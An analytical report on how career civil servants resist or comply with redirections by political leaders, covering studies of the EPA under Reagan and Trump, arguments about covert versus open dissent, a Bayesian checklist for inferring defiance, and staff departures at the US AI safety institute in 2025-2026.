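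Many officials told Golden that they had no right to block a president's policies because nobody had elected them. Some were also afraid. Appointees at the EPA kept lists of suspected troublemakers and reassigned some of them to windowless offices in distant cities. Appointees also shut career staff out of meetings and rewrote regulations themselves. This discouraged resistance and also removed opportunities for it, since staff could not leak documents they never saw.

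Golden used the categories of exit, voice, loyalty and neglect, but gave two of them unusual meanings. She counted leaking, foot-dragging and sabotage as forms of voice. She defined neglect as cooperation by default, by people who had no strong views or wanted to stay out of trouble. Officials who reluctantly did everything they were told would therefore count as neglectful, even though they were not shirking.

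People may lie about sabotage. Golden promised her interviewees anonymity, asked about their colleagues as well as themselves, and compared the accounts of current and former staff with those of outside observers. One official admitted that he had committed perjury before Congress to protect his appointed boss, which suggests that at least some interviewees spoke freely. His admission also shows that loyalty to a principal can lead an official to break the law.

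O'Leary's Seattle scientists worked for the EPA under the same president, yet they did much of what Golden's interviewees said was rare. The two accounts are compatible. O'Leary looked for guerrillas and described the ones she found, while Golden interviewed senior staff, mostly in Washington, where appointees could watch them closely. A regional office full of like-minded colleagues is a better place to organise. Golden also suggested that scientists may be more reluctant than lawyers to confront their superiors, because arguing is not part of their training. The civil rights lawyers mostly resisted their appointees openly.

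### Interviews from Trump's first term

The sociologists Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan started interviewing while events were still unfolding, so their study relied less on memory. Their *Walking the Moral Tightrope* (2023) draws on 127 interviews with middle-ranking and senior civil servants, some of whom took part more than once, in three rounds between March 2017 and March 2020. The largest groups came from the EPA and the departments of health, justice and state, because the researchers sought out agencies with the most conflict.

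Most of the officials interviewed were unhappy with the administration but tried to comply anyway. Few if any did anything extreme. Over time, many adopted practices that the researchers thought could reasonably be called resistance, although the officials seldom used the word. They preferred to see their actions as an acceptable way of adapting to new leaders. Those who felt supported by colleagues or supervisors were more likely to dissent, delay an initiative or subtly undermine it, but supervisors were mostly reluctant to give that support.

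In these interviews, loyalty to the agency and to the law mostly made officials cautious about resisting. Secretly obstructing an appointee would have violated the standards they were trying to defend. They worried about complicity in policies they thought harmful, but they seem to have worried more about breaking professional rules, including the duty to carry out lawful instructions and the ban on mixing politics with government work.

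Kucinskas calls the worst form of this conflict a "loyalty trap", also the title of her 2025 book. Officials in the trap could not both meet the president's demand for personal loyalty and uphold their usual ethical standards. Her article for the Blog of the APA, *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump*, describes a senior EPA official who questioned an unusual request from the agency's administrator. Colleagues told the official that the decision was the administrator's. She said that her office "mostly" signed despite its misgivings, and her superiors soon gave some of her duties to someone else.

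Open objection was becoming riskier, and formal procedures for dissent had become politicised, which helps explain why about a quarter of the interviewees eventually left. *Walking the Moral Tightrope* gives a lower figure of one-fifth, but it covers only first-round interviewees and stops in early 2020. Some who stayed wanted to leave but felt they couldn't, because they had student loans, were close to retirement or needed predictable hours for their families. Their staying is weak evidence of either agreement or resistance.

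An observer who measured only output could easily mistake fear for defiance. An official in international affairs, whom Kucinskas calls Yasin Abadi, had appointed superiors who wanted contradictory things, and he had seen colleagues suffer for missteps. He decided that the safest way to help was often "just doing little, quite frankly". By the end of the term he was producing less and avoiding new projects, although he still wanted to support the appointees.

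The interviewees who took the greatest risks tended to do so openly. They challenged their superiors from within and justified this by their duty to the Constitution and the public. According to the Blog of the APA, they were more likely than others to have supportive colleagues, mentors outside work and a full life in their communities. This is only an association, and confident people may find it easier to make allies.

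### What people say they would do

Surveys can reach far more people than interviews, but they usually measure what people are willing to admit or imagine. *Why Public Employees Rebel* (2020), by Gary Hollibaugh, Matthew Miles and Chad Newswander, examines what makes public employees more willing to take part in guerrilla government. Christian Schuster and colleagues studied public servants in Brazil for *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2022), and argued that people with a strong motivation to serve the public may be especially inclined to resist unprincipled leaders. Such studies can help explain who is inclined to resist and when, but they cannot establish how many people actually do.

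Answers to hypothetical questions can overstate or understate resistance. An employee risks nothing by saying she would obstruct an unethical order, but she might obey when her salary depends on it. Staff who have already obstructed such an order have good reason to deny it, even in an anonymous survey.

A list experiment is one way around the fear of confessing. Researchers give half of a sample four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have deliberately delayed an instruction I disagreed with." If the averages are 2.10 and 2.25, about 15% of people have probably done it, and nobody has had to admit it. But the method is imprecise: with 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the true share could be from 6% to 24%. If only 3%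 of officials had ever obstructed an order, a survey of that size could not distinguish that share from zero.

Brehm and Gates's *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997) covers federal employees, police officers and social workers, using evidence about conduct as well as attitudes. They found that most public employees worked hard and that few shirked or committed sabotage. In their account, people worked because they and their colleagues believed in the job, and supervisors had surprisingly little influence.

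Golden, by contrast, thought that the appointees' tactics influenced her officials' behaviour most. The disagreement matters in an agency that has just changed direction. If monitoring makes staff comply, principals who can't judge technical work should expect more quiet resistance from experts. But if staff comply because they believe in the work, resistance is more likely when a new mission conflicts with what they and their colleagues value, however closely they are watched. Both could be true, since Golden studied senior officials who met appointees regularly, while a police officer on patrol may not see a supervisor for hours.

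### Cost overruns and the problem of intent

Besides studying turnover, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu measured performance without asking anyone about it. They examined contracts overseen by federal procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government. They again used voter registrations to identify which officers belonged to the president's party, and compared the same officer's results under presidents of different parties. This helps rule out the possibility that one party simply has better officers.

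When officers and presidents were mismatched, cost overruns were on average 8% higher than the mean overrun. If a typical $1 million contract ran $100,000 over budget, a mismatched officer's would run about $108,000 over, a difference of less than 1% of the contract's price. This adds up to a lot of money across federal procurement, but no minister would notice it in a single project.

The researchers attributed the difference to morale. Officers who disagreed with their political leaders seemed less motivated to pursue the organisation's mission. Sabotage is a less natural explanation, because many government contracts have little to do with a president's agenda, and overpaying for office furniture would do little to hurt him. But cost records contain no direct evidence of motives. A small average difference could reflect many slightly demoralised officers and a few who were deliberately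 careless.

Policies can also fail badly without sabotage by career staff. Kucinskas and Zylan cite New York University research on regulations, guidance and memos that opponents of Trump's first administration had challenged in court. About three-quarters of them had been struck down or withdrawn by January 2021. Hostile officials could have drafted them badly on purpose, but haste or leaving experienced officials out of the drafting could have done the same damage. An appointee alleging sabotage would need more specific evidence, such as a draft in which an official had knowingly introduced a legal error.

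### How common covert resistance appears to be

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common quiet resistance is, but the interviews and the work of Brehm and Gates both suggest that civil servants mostly comply. Secret campaigns and deliberate sabotage appear to be rare among senior American officials, even under presidents that many of them strongly opposed. Caution, reduced effort and small delays are considerably more common, and much of that behaviour can be explained without a hostile motive.

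Rare conduct is easy to miss in a small sample. If 5% of officials had seriously obstructed a policy, a random group of 70 would contain three or four of them, and if only half admitted it, an interviewer would hear about one or two. Golden could learn of more cases by also asking officials about their colleagues, but officials don't know everything their colleagues do. Researchers also know much less about junior technical staff than about the senior officials who deal with appointees, and the EPA's leakers came from lower in the agency.

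An average for a whole government may also be a poor guide to any one office. A few leakers can expose a policy, and a few specialists who trust one another can keep a project going if their supervisor ignores it. Those conditions are more likely in a close-knit technical team than in a large department, but so is the innocent explanation that the supervisor told them to continue.

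## Whether career experts may resist elected governments

Specialists who continue an old project because an authorized supervisor told them to are not defying anyone. The ethical question arises when staff know that their principals want something else. *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (Ingber, 2018) describes two opposing views. One portrays career officials as an unaccountable "deep state" and treats any obstacle they put in a president's way as suspect. The other portrays them as a benevolent check on a president with too much power. But an official may be right to refuse some orders and not others, so any judgement has to consider what the order was and whether she defied it openly.

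### The democratic argument

The case against resistance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Elections authorise principals to set policy, within the law.
2. Career staff have no such authority, because nobody elected them and they keep their jobs whoever wins.
3. Secret resistance defeats a lawful choice and stops voters from finding out.
4. Staff should therefore give their honest advice, then carry out the policy or resign.

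Pfiffner (2022), in *President Trump and the Shallow State*, gives the view most familiar in public administration, that officials may argue against a policy but must carry it out once their superiors have heard them, provided the order is legal and ethical. The ethical condition is open to wide interpretation, since an official who dislikes a policy can usually find an ethical objection to it.

The British rule is similar. *No! Minister*, a guide for civil servants, quotes a 1983 lecture by Douglas Wass, who had recently retired as the Treasury's top official. He thought officials who believed a minister was wrong had a duty to press the point, even if this made them unpopular. If that failed, he said, they should accept the decision "as phlegmatically as possible".

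The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* argues the political appointees' side. Its author, James Sherk, advised President Trump on the civil service during his first term. He points out that career employees hold more than 99.8% of civilian federal jobs. Voters can punish a president for a bad cabinet secretary, but they have no similar way to hold a career official accountable.

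Sherk accuses a hostile minority of career staff of withholding information, delaying work and producing drafts that no court would uphold. Appointees at the Labor Department calculated that a team of 10 to 15 people planned to draft a rule at a rate of about one line per person per day. At the health department, staff allegedly got round a hiring freeze by crossing out new recruits' start dates and replacing them with the date of the day before Trump took office.

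These accounts come largely from Sherk's interviews with former appointees, who had an interest in blaming their staff for delays and failures. A draft can be slow for innocent reasons, but a false start date is harder to explain innocently. Sherk also concedes that faithful staff were a majority or close to it in most agencies.

His remedy is to let agencies dismiss career employees at will. But the most blatant resistance that Pfiffner found came from Trump's appointees, who were also unelected and whom the president could already dismiss at any time. Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, took a letter off Trump's desk that would have ended a trade agreement with South Korea, to keep him from signing it.

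A theoretical model supports the claim that resistance misleads voters. In *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, Heo and Wirsching model a voter who judges a reform by the quality of public services afterwards. Officials who oppose the reform can lower that quality. As an illustration, suppose a voter thinks a reform is equally likely to be good or bad, and knows that services are poor after 20% of good reforms and 70% of bad ones. If she then sees poor services, she should lower her estimate of the probability that the reform was good from 50% to about 22%.

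Now suppose staff secretly spoil good reforms, so that 70% of those lead to poor services too. A voter can then learn nothing about a reform from poor services, but if she doesn't know about the sabotage, she will still lower her estimate that the reform was good to 22%. If she suspects sabotage, ministers can blame it when a bad reform leads to poor services.

### Duties to the law and the evidence

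Elections authorise political leaders to act only within the law, and in the United States voters elect Congress as well as the president. The law professor Jon Michaels argues in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* (2015) that career staff, agency heads and the public check one another inside the administrative state, much as the three branches of government were meant to.

He gives three reasons why career staff can play this part. They can object without much fear of dismissal. Agency heads cannot write rules or run programmes without them. Their training, professional reputations and the law give them reasons to insist on proper procedure and accepted science. When they compile the evidence behind a regulation, they are unlikely to play down findings that contradict the president's position, and courts consider that evidence.

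Protection from dismissal is weaker now than when Michaels wrote, at least for the senior officials in Schedule Policy/Career. His theory also gives little support to secret resistance, because he accepts in a footnote that career staff who acted unilaterally would need checking too, and nobody can check resistance they don't know about. Take Care's *Let's Not Make a Constitutional Case Out of This* spells out the implication that an agency's actions are less legitimate when any one of the three groups takes too much power.

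Loyalty to the law also raises the question of who interprets it. Many statutes are vague, and according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, most people would leave the interpretation to the agency head, whose reading may be absurd or in bad faith. Michaels's argument is harder to apply in Britain, where officials answer to Parliament through their ministers. But the Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to mislead Parliament, so ministers cannot override officials' duty to the evidence there either.

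The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 bars American federal agencies from punishing employees who refuse an order that would break a law, rule or regulation (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, 2026). It doesn't protect refusals based on disagreements over policy. An outside body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board ultimately decides whether the order was illegal, so an employee who refuses risks having misread the law. Gotbaum and O'Keefe believe few employees know about the act. They report that many Social Security staff, fearing dismissal, kept giving Musk's cost-cutting team access to records after a court prohibited it.

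Shortly after Trump's first election, the law professor Jennifer Nou wrote in *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below* that staff might be tempted to resist orders to do something illegal, suppress information or doctor technical documents. She listed tactics officials had used in the past, from slowing their work to suing their own agency, but called the list "descriptive, not prescriptive".

One tactic was to work harder. EPA staff under President George W. Bush helped compile more than 600 pages on how the agency could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. The agency's head published them with a preface explaining his doubts. Publication left him free to reject the idea while letting anyone read the evidence for it.

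Nou hoped that the personal consequences of resistance would discourage people with weak reasons. This works best for open dissenters, since a leaker who expects not to be caught has much less to fear. Fear of punishment can also silence someone who is right.

Nou later set out conditions for open defiance, which Michael Herz summarised in a review for Jotwell. Appointees must have stopped listening to expert advice, and the official must have tried every internal route that had a chance of working. The official must also keep to their own field, accept the legal consequences and be responding to a clear violation of law, scientific integrity or morality. Herz objected that a violation can be clear but trivial, and suggested that the defiance should be proportionate to the wrong. Nou's *Civil Servant Disobedience* concluded that, even with these conditions, disobedience is usually hard to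 justify in practice.

The argument from harm is that some damage must be prevented before the next election. O'Leary suggests that would-be dissenters ask whether the damage they fear is immediate, permanent and irreversible, and whether it threatens health or safety. She also suggests they ask whether the decision legitimately belongs to their superiors, whether they have tried the reasonable alternatives, whether it would be more ethical to act openly or to approach sympathetic legislators before the press, and, last, whether they are correct.

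Secrecy makes that last question much harder to answer. Suppose 100 officials each override an order they believe to be disastrous, and 90 of them are right. Courts, legislators or colleagues may catch the ten mistakes if the officials act openly, but if they act in secret, ten sound policies fail without anyone learning why.

### Three orders

The premises of the democratic argument hold up differently depending on the order.

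| | Stop a lawful programme | Alter a scientific finding | Withhold a finding from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do elections authorise the order? | Yes, unless a statute requires the programme | No, they authorise a response to the evidence but not a false account of it | Usually, unless a law requires publication |
| Would an official need a mandate to defy it? | Yes, because she would be choosing the government's priorities | No, because nobody needs a mandate to refuse to lie | Yes if she publishes it herself, but not if she tells someone entitled to know |
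| Who would be hiding something from voters? | Staff, if they continue in secret | The principals | The principals, sometimes for good reasons |

**Stopping a lawful programme.** If a minister tells a testing team to stop studying bias in AI models, the democratic argument for obeying applies in full. Staff can warn him about what the country will lose, ask for the order in writing, and then comply or resign. Statutes can change this. If Congress required the programme or set money aside for it, the person stopping it may be exceeding his authority, and staff have grounds to refuse or to inform Congress. Staff at the two AI institutes would struggle to argue that, because no statute sets either institute's duties.

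When the cancelled work concerns a more dangerous subject, the case for a warning is stronger, but the case for continuing in secret is not. Suppose the minister cancels tests of whether AI models can help someone make a chemical weapon, and a scientist secretly continues them and finds a model that can. Her finding protects nobody until she tells someone with the power to act, and telling them ends the secrecy. She would have done better to take her concerns to that person at the start.

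Officials can also obey and leave a record of their objection. When Trump ordered a security clearance for his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, against the advice of career security staff, two senior aides put their disagreement in writing and complied. In Britain, a department's top official can ask for a written direction before carrying out spending she considers improper or poor value for money. In both cases the elected leader's decision stands, and investigators can later see who made it.

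**Altering a finding.** Suppose a tester finds that a model gave useful help with a dangerous chemical in 12 of 100 attempts, and her manager tells her to report 2. The minister may decide that 12 is acceptable, or order another test if he doubts the method, but he has no authority to have the first result misreported. She should refuse, and her refusal takes no legitimate decision away from him.

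Resigning quietly would be a poor substitute for refusing, because her replacement might report the false figure. If it is published anyway, she has strong grounds to tell an inspector general or a legislator. Keeping the original results where an investigator can find them is part of honest record-keeping. Pfiffner describes a comparable refusal by Donald McGahn, the White House counsel. Trump had told McGahn to arrange the removal of Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating the president, and then to create a record stating that he had received no such order.

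It can be harder to tell whether a superior is changing a finding or disagreeing with a judgement. The America First Policy Institute complains about a career lawyer at the Justice Department. Appointees asked him to justify guidance letting states reverse their pandemic changes to voting rules, and his memo argued that the guidance had no legal basis. The appointees wrote their own justification, and Sherk believes a later Supreme Court ruling proved them right. But a lawyer who openly gives unwelcome advice is following Pfiffner's rule, even if he turns out to be wrong. The appointees could see his objection and work around it.

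**Withholding a finding.** Orders of this kind are the hardest of the three to judge. One stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. An agency can have good reasons for silence. A detailed account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon could help an attacker, and developers may have shared their models on condition that the results stay private. But principals can also cite these reasons to hide an embarrassing result.

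A scientist who disagrees should first ask who else has seen the finding. If it has reached the security agencies and the relevant committees in Congress, elected representatives can act on it, and her case for going further is weak. If nobody outside her chain of command knows about a serious danger, she has good reason to tell a body authorized to receive the information. Her case becomes much stronger if officials publicly claim that the model passed, because they are then making a false statement as well as withholding the finding.

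Leaking to a journalist should come after those options, and it can mislead. In early 2020 a government architect sent outsiders a draft order on the design of federal buildings, then resigned in protest. According to the America First Policy Institute, officials had already dropped the provision that later drew the most criticism. An anonymous leaker at least lets everyone see that someone has defied the order, so the principals can respond. They cannot respond if she hides the defiance itself by slipping the finding into a report under another heading.

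### Staying to prevent something worse

Some officials defend hidden resistance by saying it prevented harm. Miles Taylor, a senior aide at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote anonymously in the *New York Times* in 2018 that he and other appointees were working to frustrate parts of Trump's agenda. Pfiffner acknowledges the argument that Taylor should have resigned, but Taylor thought he could do more good by staying.

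Almost anyone could make that defence. An official who achieves nothing can still claim that things would have been worse without her, and nobody can test the claim. Someone blocking a harmless reform could say the same. The defence also becomes more tempting as the policy gets worse, a trap Hirschman saw in officials' reasons for staying during the Vietnam War.

Four episodes that Pfiffner takes from a book by the journalist Bob Woodward give a rough idea of what delay achieved. Trump's aides removed or stalled papers on leaving the Paris climate accord and the North American and South Korean trade agreements, and a defence study slowed a decision on steel tariffs. Trump later left the Paris accord and imposed the tariffs anyway. He renegotiated parts of the North American agreement and kept the Korean one after Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, talked him out of ending it. The delay may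 have given Mattis time to make his case, but he still had to persuade the president.

An official can make her defence easier to test by deciding in advance what would count as success. A tester at an agency that has stopped publishing might write down that she will stay if, by the end of June, security officials are still getting her full results and nobody has asked her to change one. Otherwise she will leave. She could give the note to a lawyer, who would notice if she later moved the date. Taylor's article gave only an end point for the resistance, "until he is out of office", so readers could not judge whether it was working.

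Conditions like these can show that staying has failed, but they are weaker evidence that it has succeeded, because the security officials might have received the results without her. They also don't entitle her to deceive her superiors, because someone sabotaging a lawful programme could set clear goals and meet all of them too.

Concealment is easiest to defend in cases like that of Chiune Sugihara, who signed visas for Jewish refugees. People were likely to die, superiors who learned of the plan could have stopped it, and no court or legislature was going to step in. A tester who has lost an argument about which risks to study has a much weaker case for concealment.

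## How to tell whether staff have limited a redirection

When an agency's old work continues after a redirection, it is tempting to conclude that the staff have defied their principals. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. The principals wanted the old work to stop.
2. The work continued.
3. It continued because staff chose to defy the principals.
4. The staff therefore limited the redirection.

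An outsider can often check the second premise by reading what the agency publishes. The first and third are much harder to check because they concern what people wanted and intended.

### What each premise needs

An instruction to a named team, a cancelled contract or a deleted budget line is better evidence that a minister wanted work to stop than a list of new priorities that leaves it out. The minister may have announced the list mainly to please voters, and leaving a subject off it is not an order to drop that subject.

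Political leaders don't always write down what they want. A veteran EPA official told Golden that the White House office reviewing the agency's regulations under Reagan "did nothing in writing". It failed to approve some proposals, or held them up for a year. An outsider who noticed only that the rules were late could have thought career staff were stalling, when the White House was causing the delay.

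Publication counts need careful interpretation because papers appear well after the research they describe. Suppose a team finishes one study a month, and each study takes nine months to write up, review and publish. If the team obeys an order to stop on 1 March, its papers will keep appearing until around the end of November. Counts of tests run, hours worked or computing time used are more current. They should go back several years, because a programme that was already growing may keep growing for a while after a redirection, whatever its staff think of the new policy.

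An email asking colleagues to keep a project out of a briefing would support the third premise, as would a false entry on a timesheet, but a list of the team's publications would not.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on what would have happened if the staff had obeyed. If a university partner would have finished the study anyway, the staff's defiance made no difference. If the minister could end a hidden project with one phone call, the staff have delayed him but hardly reduced his power.

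### Other reasons why work continues

Staff defiance has at least six rivals as an explanation.

| Why the work continues | What would support this | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Principals want it | They ask for the results and use them | They refuse briefings or try to close the team |
| Principals do not care | They know about it and have given no instructions | They have told staff to stop |
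| Principals have not noticed | It is too small to reach their briefings | Someone removed it from their briefings |
| The old and new missions need the same tests | Staff can explain how the new mission uses each test | Staff also run tests that only the old mission needs |
| Staff are finishing projects already under way | Nothing new starts and the work tails off | New projects begin after the order |
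| Outside partners or legislators keep it alive | A partner pays for it or a legislature sets money aside | The agency pays and nobody outside asks for it |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A minister might want half of a team's tests and not know about the rest, while a university finishes an old study under a contract that nobody has cancelled.

Tests that serve both the old and new purposes are especially likely to mislead an observer. An AI model gets the same score on a test of finding software flaws whether the agency wants to warn the public or compare the model with a rival country's. An observer therefore can't tell from the test's continued use whether staff have accepted the new purpose.

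In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2019), Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon describe a more general version of the problem, which they credit to the political scientists Kiewiet and McCubbins. An agency may go unpunished because it always does what its principals want or because it is completely beyond their control. A researcher who knows only that nobody punished or overruled the agency cannot tell which.

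Permission may also result from staff influence. As Caughey and colleagues point out, officials sometimes change what politicians want. If a chemist convinces a new minister that he needs the tests he had meant to cancel, she has limited the redirection through voice, without defying anyone. Staff can also win support from outside groups, so that politicians have more to lose by punishing the agency.

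Influence of this kind may not last. Caughey and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's topographical engineers, who gained some independence in the early nineteenth century by managing what politicians learned about little-known territories, but lost it when the politics changed.

### Clean-air enforcement under Reagan

The EPA under Reagan is a good case for testing these explanations quantitatively, because Reagan was well known to want less regulation of industry and he acted on this at identifiable dates. *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood 1988) examines how vigorously the agency enforced air pollution law between 1977 and 1985.

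According to Wikisum's *Wood*, anonymous student notes whose owner does not vouch for their accuracy, Wood used monthly counts of the agency's clean-air measurements and of its actions against violators. He analysed both series with the Box-Tiao method, which first models a series' usual pattern, such as seasonal swings, and then estimates whether its level shifted after a particular event. The notes describe three such events.

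| Date | Political event | What enforcement did |
|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | Reagan takes office and starts to replace the agency's leaders | Rose at once and stayed high for several months |
| October 1981 | A budget with deep cuts takes effect, with Congress's approval | Fell |
| March 1983 | Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first head of the agency, resigns under fire from Congress | Returned to its 1980 level and kept rising |

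Golden reports that the agency's operating budget fell 23%, from $1.35 billion in President Carter's last budget to $1.04 billion two years later.

Monthly data mattered because yearly totals can hide a period of defiance. Suppose an agency takes 100 enforcement actions a month in 1980. In 1981 it takes 110 a month through September, then 50 a month through the end of 1982. The yearly totals are 1,200, 1,140 and 600, which look like a steady retreat under a new president. The monthly figures show that the agency did more than before for nine months. Wikisum reports that when Wood converted his data to annual figures, the EPA also appeared very responsive to Reagan.

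Wood concluded that elected leaders have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and the zeal to use them. Such an agency can even move its outputs in the opposite direction to what those leaders want.

But each of the three shifts has another possible explanation. The first rise began before Gorsuch took office in May 1981. Staff may have hurried to act while they still could, which is how Wikisum interprets the rise, but nobody in charge of the agency had yet told them to slow down. Enforcement cases also take time to prepare, so many of those from early 1981 probably began under Carter.

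The fall in October is also ambiguous. Staff may have decided to obey once Congress had backed the cuts, or they may have had less money for inspections and lawyers.

The recovery in enforcement in 1983 is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because the principals had changed course. Reagan replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the agency's first head in the 1970s. Golden describes how Ruckelshaus had then set out to build its reputation as a vigorous enforcer, and the agency had sued steel companies and large cities for polluting waterways. Staff who stepped up enforcement after his return were probably doing what he wanted. Wikisum argues that the rise was larger than Congress's demands could explain, but supporting that claim requires a measure of how much enforcement Congress and Ruckelshaus wanted.

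The best evidence of resistance therefore comes from about four months in 1981, between Gorsuch's arrival and the budget cuts, when enforcement was apparently still high. Even then, staff may have been enforcing the act because it was the law, not to resist her. Manheim (2020), in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, explains that Congress had written detailed operating rules into the act and assigned disputes to the courts. The Reagan administration rolled back enforcement without changing the legislation, and Congress reacted angrily. Golden adds that the administration deliberately passed up a chance to rewrite the act when it came up for renewal in 1982.

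The agency also did not publicly tell staff to stop enforcing the law. In its magazine, EPA (1982) described itself as "committed to a vigorous enforcement program", although it said it preferred to encourage voluntary compliance. The statement may have been public relations, but an inspector accused of defiance could have quoted it in her defence.

Brian Cook made a related objection in an exchange with Wood, *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy* (Cook and Wood 1989). He doubted that Wood had accurately described the agency's power and independence, and argued that a proper model must allow for several principals. On that view, staff who defied Reagan may have been obeying Congress.

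Enforcement counts are also only loosely related to the outcomes principals want. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) notes that air pollution fell even as enforcement declined. Companies may comply with the law for reasons other than enforcement, and pollution can fall because factories move abroad or coal plants close. A president who wanted to save industry money might not object to a few more warning letters if they cost companies little.

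Wood's later work put more weight on political control. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined the outputs of seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political pressure. Appointments were the most important means of control, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. This is compatible with the 1988 study if staff can delay a change without ultimately preventing it.

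According to *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, Wood and Waterman thought that researchers should next study what helps or limits political control of agencies. Researchers then made little progress, probably because this work requires data on many things at once, including an agency's expertise, its outside support and its freedom over its budget.

Golden accepted that her interviews could not show how far policy had changed. Wood's counts could show that, but they contained no direct evidence of why anyone had acted. A strong case that staff resisted therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

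### How much continued work should change anyone's mind

Bayes' theorem can combine several pieces of evidence. How far each piece should change a belief depends on how much more likely that evidence is under one explanation than under another. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that either an agency's staff are resisting an order to stop or their principals are permitting the work, and that both explanations seem equally likely at the start.

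Seeing an agency's old work continue can slightly lower the probability that staff are resisting. Suppose the work continues with probability 0.9 if principals permit it, but 0.8 if staff are resisting, because the principals may catch the staff and stop them. Among 2,000 such agencies, half of each kind, the work continues at 900 where principals permit it and 800 where staff resist. Staff are therefore resisting at 800 of the 1,700 agencies where the work continues, or about 47%, compared with 50% of all the agencies.

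Next, suppose the agency's staff publish results that the principals have plainly forbidden. Among agencies where the work has continued, this happens with probability 0.4 if staff are resisting. If principals permit the work, it happens with probability 0.05, perhaps because someone misunderstood the rules. That gives 320 agencies where staff are resisting and 45 where principals permit the work, so the probability of resistance rises to 320 out of 365, or about 88%.

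In terms of odds, the calculation is

1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.9) × (0.4 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 7.1

or about seven to one in favour of resistance. The forbidden publication multiplies the odds by eight, while continued work multiplies them by 0.89, which is close to no change at all.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. Interviews suggest that covert resistance is uncommon, so even odds may be too high a starting point.

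| Probability of resistance at the start | After the work continues | After staff publish forbidden results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 88% |
| 25% | 23% | 70% |
| 10% | 9% | 44% |

A forbidden paper is weaker evidence of resistance if the ban on publishing was vague, because staff who had permission for the work might easily publish by mistake. Starting from even odds of resistance, raising the probability of such a mistake from 0.05 to 0.3 would leave the probability of resistance at only 54%. A second forbidden paper would add less evidence than the first, because a team that misread the rules once would probably misread them again.

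The example leaves out staff who obey an order to stop. Including them helps explain why it is so tempting to infer resistance when work continues. Suppose obedience, resistance and permission are equally likely at first, and work has only a 5% chance of continuing if staff have obeyed. If work does continue, the probability of resistance rises from 33% to 46%, because obedience is now very unlikely. But the probability of permission rises to 51%, so permission is still the better explanation.

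### A checklist

Anyone who claims that staff have limited a redirection should be able to answer four questions.

1. Did the principals clearly order the work to stop? The order should come from someone with the authority to give it, and there should be proof that it reached the staff. If a statute or another principal required the work, continuing it may have been obedience. At the EPA in 1981, the president's hostility to regulation was obvious, but the Clean Air Act still told staff to enforce it.

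2. Did the staff do something contrary to the order? Starting a new project on a cancelled subject would count. Running a test that the new mission also needs would not, and neither would finishing a study during an agreed period for winding it down.

3. Is there evidence that they meant to defy it? Private messages, deliberately misleading labels and confessions all help, especially if they agree with one another. Confusion, overwork and a supervisor's permission are innocent explanations to rule out first.

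4. Did the work persist once the principals noticed? If they stopped it, the staff had only delayed them. If they knew about it and chose to let it go on, it became permitted continuation from that point. The strongest evidence of a limit would be that they tried to stop the work and had to give up because they could not manage without the people who refused to abandon it.

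## Departures and continued testing at the US institute

The US institute lost its first director within weeks of President Trump's return to office in January 2025. Two more directors had gone by August 2026, and on 8 November it still had no permanent head. Its testers kept working, although the White House restricted what they could publish.

### A dated list of departures

The table separates people who chose to go from people whose superiors made the choice for them.

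| Date | Who | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director | Announced that she was leaving about two weeks after Trump took office | Exit, motive unknown |
| March 2025 | 73 probationary employees across NIST | NIST dismissed them | Removal |
| During 2025 | Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer | Left government and joined the Brookings Institution, a think tank | Exit, motive unknown |
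| April 2026 | Collin Burns, director | The White House had him out after four days | Removal |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall, director | Resigned after three months | Unclear |
| By November 2026 | Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Became an adviser, withdrew from model testing and may since have left | Unclear |

Kelly had worked on economic policy in President Biden's White House, so she may have expected the new administration to replace her anyway. She gave no public reason for leaving and later joined Anthropic.

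Counts of dismissals at NIST differ because some cover planned dismissals and others cover actual ones. In February 2025, news reports said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people. In early March it dismissed 73, roughly 2% of its workforce. Later that month, a federal judge in Maryland ordered the Commerce Department and other agencies to reinstate probationary staff. Commerce put its own on paid leave, then dismissed them again in April after an appeals court suspended the order, so a tally of dismissal notices could count the same person twice.

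Nobody seems to have published a figure for the institute alone, and the NIST total of 73 is a poor guide to how many AI testers lost their jobs. The institute was young, so cuts to recent recruits were likely to affect it, but NIST's semiconductor offices also had many recent recruits.

A fuller list would include junior and mid-level specialists, whose departures rarely make the news. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News mentions in passing that the institute "has experienced departures", but gives no number. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether its turnover has been unusual for a small technical office whose staff could earn far more in industry.

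### Two directors in one spring

Burns was an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. MeriTalk, relaying the *Washington Post*, reports that the White House asked him to resign once it realised this. Transformer also attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy to the company. MeriTalk counts him among the directors who resigned, and personnel records might well list him the same way, but the White House made the decision. He had also held the post too briefly to have resisted anything. The episode is better evidence of disagreement among the institute's superiors, since someone in government had presumably approved his appointment days before the White House reversed it.

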